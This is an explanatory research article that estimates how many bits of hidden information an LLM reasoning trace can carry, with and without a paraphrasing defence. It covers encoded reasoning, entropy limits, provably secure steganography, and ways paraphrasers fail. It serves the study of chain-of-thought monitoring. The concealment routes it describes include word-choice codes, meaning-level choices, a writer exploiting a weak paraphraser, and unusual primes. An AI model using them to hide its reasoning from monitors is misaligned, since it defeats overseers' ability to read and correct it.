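# Estimating how much hidden information a reasoning trace can carry, in bits per token

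## Reasoning traces, hidden messages and bits

A large language model writes its output one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of characters, about four bytes of English on average. Before answering a hard question, most current models write out some working, in which they restate the problem, try a method, check a figure, and sometimes give up and start again. This working is the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to produce long traces. In its basic form, this training rewards a correct final answer and does not directly reward or penalize the trace's wording. Companies with closed models mostly hide the traces from users, as Ronacher (2026) notes in *What Is Reasoning*, while open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show them.

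Overseers read traces, or have another model read them, to catch bad intentions before they turn into actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons this should work. The first is that some reasoning has to appear in the trace. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers each time the model computes a token, and it can return from the top of the stack to the bottom only through a token the model has written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. The second is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The paper cites traces of misbehaving models that contain phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

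The architectural argument shows that some of the information a model needs is in the trace but, as Korbak and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that a person can read it there. They expect people to be able to read it by default, because models learn to write from human text. However, nothing in the architecture forces a model to use words in their ordinary sense.

Suppose the writer of a reasoning trace could put either "so the total is 12" or "hence the total is 12", and both would fit. If the writer and a reader have agreed beforehand that "so" means yes and "hence" means no, the choice also gives that reader the answer to a yes-or-no question, which is one bit. Ten such choices would carry ten bits, enough to single out one message among 1,024. A reader who doesn't know this shared convention learns only that the total is 12. A writer can also hide information in the meaning of the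 text, by choosing which of several acceptable things to say, such as which example to use or which of two independent steps to put first. A rewrite that changes the words but keeps the meaning will disturb information hidden in word choice far more than information hidden in meaning.

### The writer, the paraphraser and the reader

Hiding a message in text that looks ordinary is called steganography. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, study it in language models using a three-step pipeline. A writer gets a question and a message, and answers the question in text that conceals the message. A paraphraser, which is a separate model, rewords that text while keeping its meaning. A reader then tries to recover the message from the reworded text. In most of their experiments, the paraphraser was GPT-3.5-Turbo and the writer was built on the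 stronger GPT-4. They chose a weaker paraphraser because one that could read the hidden content might carry it over into the new version.

In the case that worries overseers most, the writer and the reader are the same model, which writes something at token 500 and uses it at token 3,000. The paraphraser would then have to reword the trace in pieces, so that the model always continues from the reworded text instead of its own. Because the writer and reader share parameters, any habit that training instils in the writer is already present in the reader, without any exchange of a key. However, the model has to do all the encoding and decoding within its own computation, without an outside program.

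Roger and Greenblatt built a toy version. A fictional user's biography pointed indirectly to a US presidential election, the election revealed the user's politics, and the model had to give a political answer the user would like. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to begin its answer with one of 18 bland opening sentences, one for each election from 1952 to 2020. The fine-tuned model matched the user's politics more often than a model that answered directly. This advantage disappeared when the openings were picked at random, so the model was using information encoded in its choice of opening.

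Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, add two roles: an auditor, who wants to know whether a text hides anything, and a sentinel, a trusted model about as capable as the reader but without the convention. They define the steganographic gap as how much more the text helps the reader at some task than it helps the sentinel. They measure the gap in the task's units, such as percentage points of accuracy, and there is no general way to convert it to bits per token.

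### What encoded reasoning is and is not

The term "encoded reasoning" comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which considers how a trace could fail to reflect the process behind an answer. The trace might justify a conclusion that was already fixed. Its length alone might give the model time for computation that the words don't show, which is a separate problem because it needs no message. Or the model might put useful information into punctuation, word choice and phrasing in a way people cannot understand, which is encoded reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues saw no sign of this in the model they tested, whose accuracy stayed about the same when another model reworded its traces. Roger and Greenblatt similarly define encoded reasoning as a model hiding intermediate steps in its text and later decoding them to reach a better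 answer.

Hiding a message in a trace is narrower than leaving out the real reasons for an answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, put them to 12 open-weight models, and examined the cases where a hint had changed the answer. The share of those cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. These rates depend a good deal on the grading method. Young reports that three classification methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So*, describe a related gap between the reasoning that models follow and the reasoning they report. But an unmentioned hint does not have to pass through the wording of the trace, because the model can take it directly from the prompt. The omission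 would therefore be just as serious if the trace's hidden capacity were zero bits.

Traces can also become illegible without any motive to conceal. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how traces drift away from normal language when training rewards only correct answers. They reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that reads as gibberish, and recall that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese. They prove that this kind of training allows unlimited drift, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed body of example texts does not. They also cite work by Jose (2025) in which cutting the illegible passages out of traces considerably lowered performance, so the model was apparently using them. Unlike encoded reasoning, illegible text is conspicuous, so an overseer who sees it at least knows that there is something to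 worry about.

Drift also does not measure hidden content. Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between human language and the model's output. A model that always wrote the same bizarre sentence would score very high on drift but could carry no message, because its output never varies. By contrast, a writer could hide a message by using a convention to choose among ordinary phrasings, and would show no drift if each phrasing kept its ordinary frequency. Legibility scores can miss hidden content too. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers define legibility inconsistently, and one definition is whether a human can read and follow the trace. Well-made encoded reasoning passes that test. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought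 Monitorability* (2025) treats coverage as a separate property, and encoded reasoning would fail on it because coverage requires the trace to contain the reasoning behind the answer in a form the overseer can find.

Encoded reasoning can also be confused with a hidden message meant for another system. The writer of such a message already has the information and only needs to hide it from observers. In encoded reasoning, the writer has to work out an intermediate result, hide it, read it back, and compute the next result from it. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, tested the two abilities separately and found that models learn to hide messages much more readily than they learn to reason covertly. They also state that nobody has yet observed such covert reasoning in a production model. Their terms may confuse readers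 of older papers. They call the concealed kind "steganographic reasoning" and keep "encoded reasoning" for text that is illegible and not disguised as ordinary text, while Anwar and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. The informal taxonomy *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* lists steganography and linguistic drift as separate types for much the same reason, and includes a plea to stop calling drift steganography.

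The same arithmetic applies to hidden messages and hidden intermediate steps, although they differ in difficulty. A hidden intermediate step is a message from the model to itself, which it also has to encode in its choice of words.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Information theory measures a message by how unpredictable it is. If a message $M$ takes the value $m$ with probability $p(m)$, its entropy is

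$$H(M) = -\sum_m p(m)\log_2 p(m)$$

and the unit is the bit. Take 16 equally likely phrasings. Each has probability 1/16, the logarithm of which is −4, so the entropy is 4 bits. (One of Roger and Greenblatt's tests has just this form, with 16 possible openings for an answer.) If the writer instead used one favourite phrasing 90% of the time and spread the rest evenly over the other 15, the entropy would drop to about 0.86 bits. The number of available phrasings matters less than how freely the writer moves among them.

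Conditional entropy is the unpredictability that remains once something else is known. If $\hat M$ is the reader's guess at the message, then

$$H(M\mid \hat M) = -\sum_{m,\hat m} p(m,\hat m)\log_2 p(m\mid \hat m)$$

is the average uncertainty about $M$ that is left after seeing the guess. Text entropy is a conditional entropy as well: the average unpredictability of the model's text, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty has gone down:

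$$I(M;\hat M) = H(M) - H(M\mid \hat M)$$

Now suppose a paraphraser between the writer and the reader turns 13 of the 16 phrasings into the same stock sentence and leaves the other three unchanged. The writer still uses all 16 equally often, so the reader can identify the phrasing with certainty 3/16 of the time. The rest of the time there are 13 equally likely candidates, which leaves $\log_2 13 \approx 3.7$ bits of uncertainty. On average, about 3.01 of the original 4 bits remain unknown, so the mutual information is about 0.99 bits.

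That figure depends on how the writer uses the phrasings. After the paraphraser has done its work, the reader can see four distinct results, and a writer who made those four equally likely would get 2 bits through. No way of using the 16 phrasings does better, so 2 bits is the capacity. In general, for a channel that takes in a text $X$ and delivers a text $Y$,

$$C = \max_{p(X)} I(X;Y)$$

where the maximum runs over every way of encoding messages into acceptable texts, including ways nobody has thought of. For a long trace one divides by the number of tokens. Residual capacity is the same quantity with the paraphraser in the channel. Roger and Greenblatt use the word more loosely, for the mutual information that one particular scheme achieves, and such a figure can fall well short of the maximum.

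Even a modest error rate can greatly reduce capacity. With two phrasings and a paraphraser that swaps them 11% of the time, the reader is right in 89% of cases, yet the capacity is only half a bit per choice. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a sender can make the error rate on long messages as low as desired if the sending rate stays below capacity, so capacity counts the bits that can pass reliably. The definition also puts no limit on the reader's ability. Anwar and colleagues give the example of encryption, which can leave all of the Shannon information in a text and still make it useless to a reader with limited ability. A real model may therefore get much less out of a trace than the capacity allows.

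### Units

Papers report hidden information per token, per kilobyte of text, per answer, or per bit of text entropy. Converting between the first two requires assuming a number of bytes per token. At four bytes per token, a kilobyte is about 250 tokens, so Roger and Greenblatt's headline limit of 3 bits per kilobyte after paraphrasing is about 0.012 bits per token, or one bit every 80-odd tokens. They did not measure this per-token figure, since they give answer lengths only in bytes. The ratio of bytes to tokens can be quite different for code, mathematics and languages other than English.

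A figure per answer is hard to interpret without the length of the answer. A figure per bit of text entropy adjusts for how much choice the writer has, which is small in a line of arithmetic and large in advice on planning a holiday. In Roger and Greenblatt's data, the answers of one small model, Llama2-7B-Chat, to a set of general instructions averaged 1,274 bytes and 783 bits of entropy. At that rate, 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte is about half a percent of the text's entropy.

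Estimating a trace's capacity, before and after paraphrasing, requires both theory and experiment. A small capacity is not necessarily reassuring, because small rates add up over a long trace. At 0.012 bits per token, a trace of 40,000 tokens can carry 480 hidden bits, or about sixty characters of plain text. Information theory alone is not enough to determine whether that is too little for a dangerous plan.

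## How much a trace can carry before it is paraphrased

A trace of $L$ tokens, each from a vocabulary of $V$, can take at most $V^L$ forms, so it can convey at most $L\log_2 V$ bits, or $\log_2 V$ bits per token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 15 bits per token. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li et al., 2025) applies the same bound to the useful information that a trace gives about the program a model is trying to write. The longer, self-correcting traces in the paper's comparison have between 2,000 and 7,000 tokens. At 15 bits per token, the longest could carry 105,000 bits, or about 13 kilobytes. Doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit per token.

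Readable text carries far less information than the vocabulary ceiling allows. Reaching the ceiling would require every token to be equally likely at every position, which produces gibberish. The ceiling is still useful because it holds for any text, including traces that have drifted away from normal language.

### The entropy ceiling

The limit is much lower if the text has to look like the model's normal output. Suppose a model normally uses one phrasing 90% of the time and another 10%. Using both equally often would send one bit per choice, but the rare phrasing would appear five times as often as normal. If the model has to keep the 90:10 split, each choice can carry at most 0.47 bits, which is the entropy of that split.

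The general argument is short. Let $M$ be a random message, $K$ the key that the writer and reader share, $Q$ the prompt and $X$ the text. The message is independent of the key and the prompt. What the reader can learn about it from the text is

$$I(M;X\mid K,Q) = H(X\mid K,Q) - H(X\mid K,Q,M) \le H(X\mid K,Q) \le H(X\mid Q)$$

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative, and the second because knowing the key can only reduce the average uncertainty about the text. If the text keeps its normal distribution, $H(X\mid Q)$ is just the entropy of the model's ordinary output, which is a sum over tokens:

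$$H(X\mid Q) = \sum_t H(X_t \mid Q, X_{<t})$$

The average payload per token therefore cannot exceed the text entropy per token, however good the code is.

Roger and Greenblatt estimated this sum for Llama2-7B-Chat by generating one answer to each question, computing the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at every position, and adding up the results. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, they got the 783 bits over 1,274 bytes mentioned earlier, or 0.61 bits per byte. On AQUA-RAT, a set of maths questions, they got 521 bits over 807 bytes, or 0.65 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, both come to roughly 2.5 bits per token, a sixth of the vocabulary ceiling. The two figures differ by less than their margins of error, so they don't show that maths leaves a writer less room than general advice. The conversion probably overstates the per-token figure for maths, since digits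 and symbols make short tokens.

The figure varies with the model and its settings. *STEAD* (2026), which compares steganography schemes, lists 3.48 bits per token for Qwen2, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at a sampling temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the prompt determines the whole output and the entropy is zero. Any hidden message would then have to change the text, but an overseer would notice the change only by running the model again on the same prompt.

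The derivation assumes that the message is random given the prompt, which is not true when the hidden content is an intermediate step that the model works out from the prompt. In Roger and Greenblatt's toy experiment, a model that had learned the code perfectly would always give the same opening sentence to the same biography, so the entropy of the opening, computed from the model's own probabilities, would be zero. Yet with 18 possible openings, the opening would still carry up to 4.2 bits for a reader who had not worked out the election. For encoded reasoning, the entropy ceiling must therefore come from a reference model that writes normally and does not compute the hidden step, because low entropy measured on the suspect model itself is weak evidence that the trace carries little hidden information.

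### Measurements on reasoning models

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured token entropy in the traces of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. They had it answer problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and collected more than a million tokens at temperature 1. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. They do not state the base of their logarithm, but machine-learning software normally uses natural logarithms, which would make 0.672 about 0.97 bits.

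Wang and colleagues do not report the average entropy, but those percentiles limit what it could be. If every token had the lowest entropy that its band allows, the average would be 0.2 bits per token. The upper end depends on the top fifth. If those tokens were on average as unpredictable as an even choice among seven or eight options, the overall average would be at most about 0.9 bits. For the average to reach the 2.5 bits of Llama2-7B-Chat, the top fifth would have to be as unpredictable as an even choice among more than 2,000 tokens, which is not believable for competent mathematics. The ceiling for traces of this kind is therefore probably between 0.2 and 0.9 bits per token, well below the 2023 figure. The two models differ in size, training and task, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is due to reasoning itself.

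Reasoning traces are long, so they can carry more hidden information in total than a shorter answer even at a lower rate per token. *PEAR* (Huang, Lu and Zhang, 2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote about 15,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024. At 0.2 to 0.9 bits per token, that is roughly 3,000 to 13,000 bits, compared with 783 for the average Llama answer. Huang and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature than Wang and colleagues, which would reduce the total somewhat. They also found that the trace consistently has higher average entropy than the final answer, and that models with higher average entropy tend to write longer responses.

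Entropy is spread very unevenly across a trace, so a writer that has to look normal could hide very little in most of the tokens. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 45.9 million tokens from three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, and the tokens that contributed most were mainly transition words such as "wait" and "but". Wang and colleagues also found high entropy at words like "however", "since" and "suppose", and low entropy at word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas.

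Many of the high-entropy tokens are forks, where the choice of word also determines what the model tries next. When Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature at these tokens, accuracy fell much more than when they lowered it at all the others. Ordinary sampling already chooses the branch partly at random, so a writer can use a random message to choose it instead, and the reasoning will be no worse on average if the probabilities stay the same.

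Huang and colleagues removed high-entropy tokens from Qwen3-4B's finished traces and gave the shortened traces back to the model. Its accuracy held steady or improved when they kept the 80% or 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy, but fell sharply when they kept 40% or fewer. This means much of the measured entropy is in tokens the model can do without once the trace exists. But deleting those tokens would not necessarily delete a message, because a reader could still tell from the text after a fork which branch the model took.

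### What reinforcement learning does to the ceiling

Reinforcement learning often reduces entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems with a standard algorithm, and its entropy fell to a low level. They attribute the fall mainly to tokens in answers that scored better than average. Training makes those tokens more likely, which concentrates probability on fewer options. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that many algorithms of this family naturally lower entropy.

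*No Free Lunch* (2025) gives an empirical formula for the relation, which it credits to Cui and colleagues (2025):

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is the model's performance, $H$ is its average entropy per token, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $a$ is positive, performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its limit, $b-a$, when entropy is zero. If this relation always held, the best-performing model would also have the least room for hidden messages.

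Training does not always lower a model's entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues added an adaptive bonus that kept entropy near its starting level, and the model ended up more accurate on AIME 2024 than one trained without the bonus. They could also make entropy rise by changing a single setting from 0.2 to 0.28. This setting limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. Wang and colleagues used the same higher limit when they trained the base version of Qwen3-14B. The tokens with the most entropy at the start tended to gain the most, and about 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same before and after training. Petrenko and colleagues report that their entropy-preserving methods produce models that perform better and are easier to train further. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep entropy high, which also keeps the ceiling on hidden content high.

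Training can also lower the ceiling. Huang and colleagues trained models with a penalty on entropy in the trace, which shortened responses by 37.8% to 59.4% and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Unless the entropy per token rose, the ceiling for a whole response fell by at least the same percentage. These changes make a ceiling measured on one model a poor guide to the ceiling for its next version. Because these studies compute entropy from the trained model's own probabilities, a collapse in entropy does not show that the model has stopped encoding steps it derives from the prompt.

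### Hiding a message without changing the distribution

The entropy ceiling depends on the text keeping its normal distribution. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin gave a way to measure how far a text departs from it. Write $P_C$ for the distribution of ordinary text and $P_S$ for the distribution of text with a message inside. Cachin's measure of security is the relative entropy between them, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

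$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

A scheme is $\epsilon$-secure if this divergence is at most $\epsilon$, and perfectly secure if it is zero. In that case the two distributions are identical, so no statistical test can distinguish them better than guessing. Security is measured against what the same writer would normally produce, whereas drift is measured against human language.

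The writer that uses a 90:10 choice evenly gains 0.53 bits per choice over the honest 0.47, and its relative entropy is also 0.53 bits per choice. These amounts add up across independent choices. Over a long text, at a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance that the best possible test misses the writer roughly halves with every two choices. A writer that needs to stay hidden can therefore use the extra capacity only briefly.

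Perfect security is unattainable for messages hidden in photographs. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, explains that it requires knowing the exact distribution of ordinary covers, which nobody knows for digital images. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next token as it writes, so a program with access to those probabilities has the exact distribution it needs to imitate.

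A scheme can hide information at a positive rate even when its output must perfectly match the distribution of the cover text. Most early schemes with perfect security had rates that fell toward zero as the text grew, but Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, proved that a positive rate is possible when the symbols of the cover are independent of one another. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a perfectly secure scheme for sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. As the blocks of text get longer, the number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the entropy of the source, which is the upper limit.

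For a message and a text of given size, one can ask for the best possible scheme exactly. A coupling is a joint distribution of two random quantities whose separate distributions are fixed in advance. Here the two quantities are the message, which encryption has made to look random, and the text, which has to keep its normal distribution. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states the two theorems that matter. An encoding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, and among perfectly secure procedures, those that convey the most information are exactly the ones that come from a minimum-entropy coupling. The reason for the second theorem is visible in an identity that *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) uses:

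$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

The first two terms on the right are fixed, so the mutual information is largest when the joint entropy $H(X,Y)$ is smallest.

When the message is short, the best coupling can convey much less than the entropy ceiling. With one random bit and a single 90:10 choice, it conveys about 0.11 bits, less than a quarter of the 0.47 available. Spreading a longer message over many choices wastes less of the available entropy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) built a scheme of this kind for language models. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes the scheme as accumulating information about a fixed-length message from token to token until the reader can determine the whole message.

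Finding the exact minimum joint entropy is computationally hard. According to *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), the best algorithms guarantee a joint entropy within one bit of the minimum, and the gap consistently reduces capacity. That guarantee would be of little use for a method that coupled each token of a reasoning trace separately, since a token can carry less than one bit on average. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* adds that the 2023 scheme makes some decoding errors and is slow with a vocabulary of realistic size.

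All these results describe what software could do with a shared key and full access to the probabilities. Experiments are needed to show how much of the ceiling a trained model reaches on its own. The theorems also assume that the text arrives unaltered, and without that assumption the text can carry much less hidden information. *STEAD* reports that one earlier scheme, designed to survive changes to the text, carried 13.81 bits per 1,000 tokens in the Qwen2 text with 3.48 bits of entropy per token, which is 0.4% of the ceiling.

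### The square root law

A writer that imitates its normal output only approximately faces a lower limit. Suppose it lets the message decide a small fraction $\epsilon$ of its choices, and that this slightly shifts how often each option appears. Over $n$ tokens the payload is proportional to $n\epsilon$. For small shifts, relative entropy grows with the square of the shift, so over the whole text it comes to about $cn\epsilon^2$ for some constant $c$. To keep the risk of detection fixed, the writer has to hold this total below some value $d$:

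$$cn\epsilon^2 \le d \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\epsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{dn}{c}}$$

The total payload grows with the square root of the trace's length, so the rate per token shrinks towards zero as the trace gets longer. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the simplest case, in which a cover four times as long can hide only twice as much at the same risk of detection.

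If a writer could safely hide 100 bits in 1,000 tokens, it could hide 1,000 bits in 100,000 tokens, and its rate would drop from 0.1 to 0.01 bits per token. The relevant length is all the text an overseer can test together. If an overseer pools 1,000 traces of 1,000 tokens each, the same writer could safely hide about 3,200 bits across them, or just over 3 bits per trace. An overseer who keeps and pools traces therefore has a large advantage over one who checks them one at a time.

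Some versions of the law allow slightly more hidden information. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that a writer who can safely change on the order of $\sqrt n$ symbols can hide on the order of $\sqrt n\log n$ bits. The extra $\log n$ factor arises because no noise disturbs the text. The number of hidden bits per symbol still tends to zero as $n$ grows.

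Sources disagree about how widely the square-root law applies. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* claims that it holds for any method of hiding and any method of detection. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results with a "pinch of salt", because the proofs rest on fairly restrictive assumptions and other reasonable models allow a payload that grows in proportion to length. The perfectly secure schemes above show mathematically that the second view is right. The square-root limit comes from a mismatch that the writer cannot remove. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* notes that a sender who can write the cover text, rather than only alter an existing one, can avoid this limit and hide on the order of $n$ bits.

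The simple derivation also assumes that the choices are independent and alike, and that the overseer knows exactly what normal text looks like. These assumptions cause problems even for images. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) finds the law unusable as it stands, because a uniform image can hide much less than a highly textured one of the same size. The problem is worse for reasoning traces, where more than half the tokens are almost fully predictable, so the $n$ in the formula should probably be closer to the number of high-entropy tokens than to the total.

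There seems to be no published proof or test of the square root law for text from language models, and there are arguments both for and against it holding. The law would not apply to a scheme that uses the model's exact probabilities. A habit learned in training would probably match the normal frequencies only roughly, which is the situation the law describes. But to detect the habit, an overseer would need to know what the traces would have looked like without it. After reinforcement learning, there is usually no copy of the model without the habit to compare with, and an earlier version would differ for many unrelated reasons. Without a good reference, a small, steady deviation could go unnoticed for a long time, and its payload would grow in proportion to the length of the trace.

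## What paraphrasing removes and what it leaves

The ceilings above are for a reader who sees exactly the text that the writer produced. With a paraphraser in between, the text passes through what information theory calls a noisy channel. With $M$ for the message, $X$ for the original trace, $Y$ for the reworded one and $\hat M$ for the reader's guess, the channel is

$$M \to X \to Y \to \hat M$$

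The arrows mean that, for a given prompt $Q$ and key $K$, each item depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Whenever that is true, the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(M;\hat M\mid K,Q) \le I(M;Y\mid K,Q) \le I(M;X\mid K,Q)$$

By the data processing inequality, rewording a trace can never add information about the message, and no reader, however capable, can recover what the paraphraser has removed. This is true of every code, so an overseer can rely on it without knowing which code a model might use. But the inequality doesn't show how much information paraphrasing removes, because it also holds for a paraphraser that copies the trace word for word.

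The chain can break in two places. First, a model stores internal results for each token it has written, and if it keeps them after the paraphraser replaces the text, it still has access to $X$. The developer has to discard these results along with the original words. Second, the paraphraser may put the message back into the new wording if it has access to the message or can infer it from the prompt. A copy of the writer would be a poor paraphraser, since it might compute the same intermediate step and phrase things the same way.

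A paraphraser that decoded a hidden step and wrote it out plainly would add no Shannon information, but it would make the step easier for a limited reader to use. The overseer could then read the step too.

### Splitting a trace into meaning and wording

Sort all possible traces into groups, so that two traces are in the same group if they mean the same thing, and let $S$ be the group that a trace belongs to. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, use groups of this sort, which they call synonymous classes, and require each piece of text to belong to exactly one. The trace then determines its own meaning, and its entropy splits into two parts:

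$$H(X\mid Q) = H(S\mid Q) + H(X\mid S,Q)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the meaning, which measures how unpredictable the trace's content is. The second is the entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed. For example, the choice between two methods of finding the total contributes to the first term, and the choice between "so the total is 12" and "hence the total is 12" contributes to the second.

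Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, defines an ideal paraphraser. It returns a text with the same meaning, depends on the original only through that meaning, and never sees the hidden message. The definition concerns messages between AI agents, but it applies equally well to a trace. With such a paraphraser the chain has an extra link:

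$$M \to X \to S \to Y$$

Everything the reader learns about the message now has to pass through $S$, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I(M;Y\mid K,Q) \le I(M;S\mid K,Q) \le H(S\mid K,Q) \le H(S\mid Q)$$

The last two steps are the same as in the derivation of the entropy ceiling, with the meaning in place of the text. The hidden information that survives an ideal paraphrase is therefore at most the entropy of the meaning, given the context. Denamganaï only sketches a proof of this proposition, but every step in it is a standard inequality.

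As with the entropy ceiling, $H(S\mid Q)$ should come from a reference model that writes normally. Measuring the entropy of the paraphrased text $Y$ instead would be a mistake. The paraphraser's own choices of wording add to that entropy, so $Y$ may be as varied as the original, but those choices are unrelated to the message and add nothing to what the reader can learn.

By the same argument, paraphrasing cannot remove any information that the writer put into the choice of meaning, because a reader can recover $S$ from $Y$ if $Y$ has the same meaning as $X$. Denamganaï credits this result to Theorem 4 of *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), by Motwani and colleagues. An ideal paraphraser therefore leaves exactly $I(M;S\mid K,Q)$, and a second pass removes nothing more.

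Denamganaï's experiment shows, in a simple case, how paraphrasing removes information hidden in wording. In a simulated market, the first letter of one seller's message told a second seller whether to keep or lower its price. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reworded the messages and changed the first letter in 76 of 80 cases in one batch and in all 160 in another. In the first batch's coded markets, rewording shifted the distribution of the second seller's price moves by 0.615 on a scale from 0 to 1, after a correction for chance variation. A copy of the same seller model without the private instruction about the code did not react to the rewording. The experiment used a first letter because rewording destroys it easily, so the result is weak evidence about sturdier codes. By design, the test also cannot detect a code that the sellers carry in what they choose to say rather than how they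 word it.

### An example with numbers

An imaginary trace of 1,000 tokens has 600 bits of entropy if its text averages 0.6 bits per token, a rate within the range estimated above for mathematics. Suppose the model chooses ten times between two equally good approaches to a sub-problem, which gives 10 bits. It tests a formula five times, each time on one of eight equally likely values, which gives 15 bits. It also runs four independent checks in one of 24 equally likely orders, which gives 4.6 bits. If these choices are independent and everything else is wording, the meaning has about 30 bits of entropy and the wording about 570.

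An ideal paraphraser would remove 95% of the capacity, reducing the ceiling from 600 bits to 30, or from 0.6 to 0.03 bits per token. A trace of 40,000 tokens with the same mix of choices could still carry up to about 1,200 hidden bits, or about 150 characters of plain text.

The ceiling depends on what counts as meaning. The choice of test values and the order of the checks don't affect the conclusion, so one could count two traces as equivalent if they reach the same result by the same approaches. Under this looser definition, the ceiling would be only 10 bits, but the paraphraser would have to pick different test values, redo the arithmetic for them, and reorder the checks without breaking the reasoning.

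### Where real paraphrasers fall short

According to Roger and Greenblatt, paraphrasing can fail because a trusted paraphraser has to be weaker than the model whose text it rewrites. Sometimes the paraphraser can interpret the text perfectly but cannot write a good replacement. If the trace illustrates an abstract idea with an example, a weak model may be unable to produce another example and build the passage around it. They also give the more extreme case of a large prime number that a model has chosen for cryptography. The paraphraser may detect that the choice could hide something but be unable to generate a new prime. There are about $2^{1013}$ primes with 1,024 binary digits, so a free choice among them can carry over 1,000 bits, which could be more than the rest of a long trace carries after paraphrasing.

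At other times the paraphraser can't identify which details matter. Swapping two successive function calls in a program may be harmless or may break it, and it can take a deep understanding of the codebase to know which. A cautious paraphraser leaves the order alone, so any information in the order gets through. Almost any reader can tell that "so" and "hence" are interchangeable in natural language, but separating wording from meaning in code depends on understanding what the program does, which a weak model may not be able to do.

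As a partial remedy, Roger and Greenblatt suggest an evaluator that penalizes hard-to-paraphrase text. It could penalize a model for not using the standard example of a phenomenon, or for using a prime that does not come from a common cryptographic library. It could also enforce coding standards that leave fewer arbitrary choices. These measures reduce $H(S\mid Q)$ itself by making what the model says more predictable. They also restrict honest models, which sometimes have good reasons to choose an unusual example.

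A paraphraser can also leave a hidden message in place because it fails to detect it. Roger and Greenblatt consider a hidden string of $n$ bits that the reader and the paraphraser each detect with probability $q$, independently. The string gets through when the reader detects it and the paraphraser does not, so the average payload is about $nq(1-q)$ bits. For a 30-bit string, this is 7.5 bits at $q=0.5$ and 2.7 bits at $q=0.9$, even though the paraphraser detects nine strings in ten at the higher value.

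The bound for the ideal paraphraser extends to a real one if one adds a term for leaked wording. By the same reasoning as before,

$$I(M;Y\mid K,Q) \le H(S\mid Q) + I(X;Y\mid S,Q)$$

The extra term is the information the new text gives about the old wording, beyond what the meaning already gives. It is zero for an ideal paraphraser. In the 1,000-token example, a paraphraser that leaked 5% of the 570 bits of wording would raise the ceiling from 30 bits to about 58. Because wording has much more entropy than meaning, even a small leak can add more to the ceiling than the meaning does.

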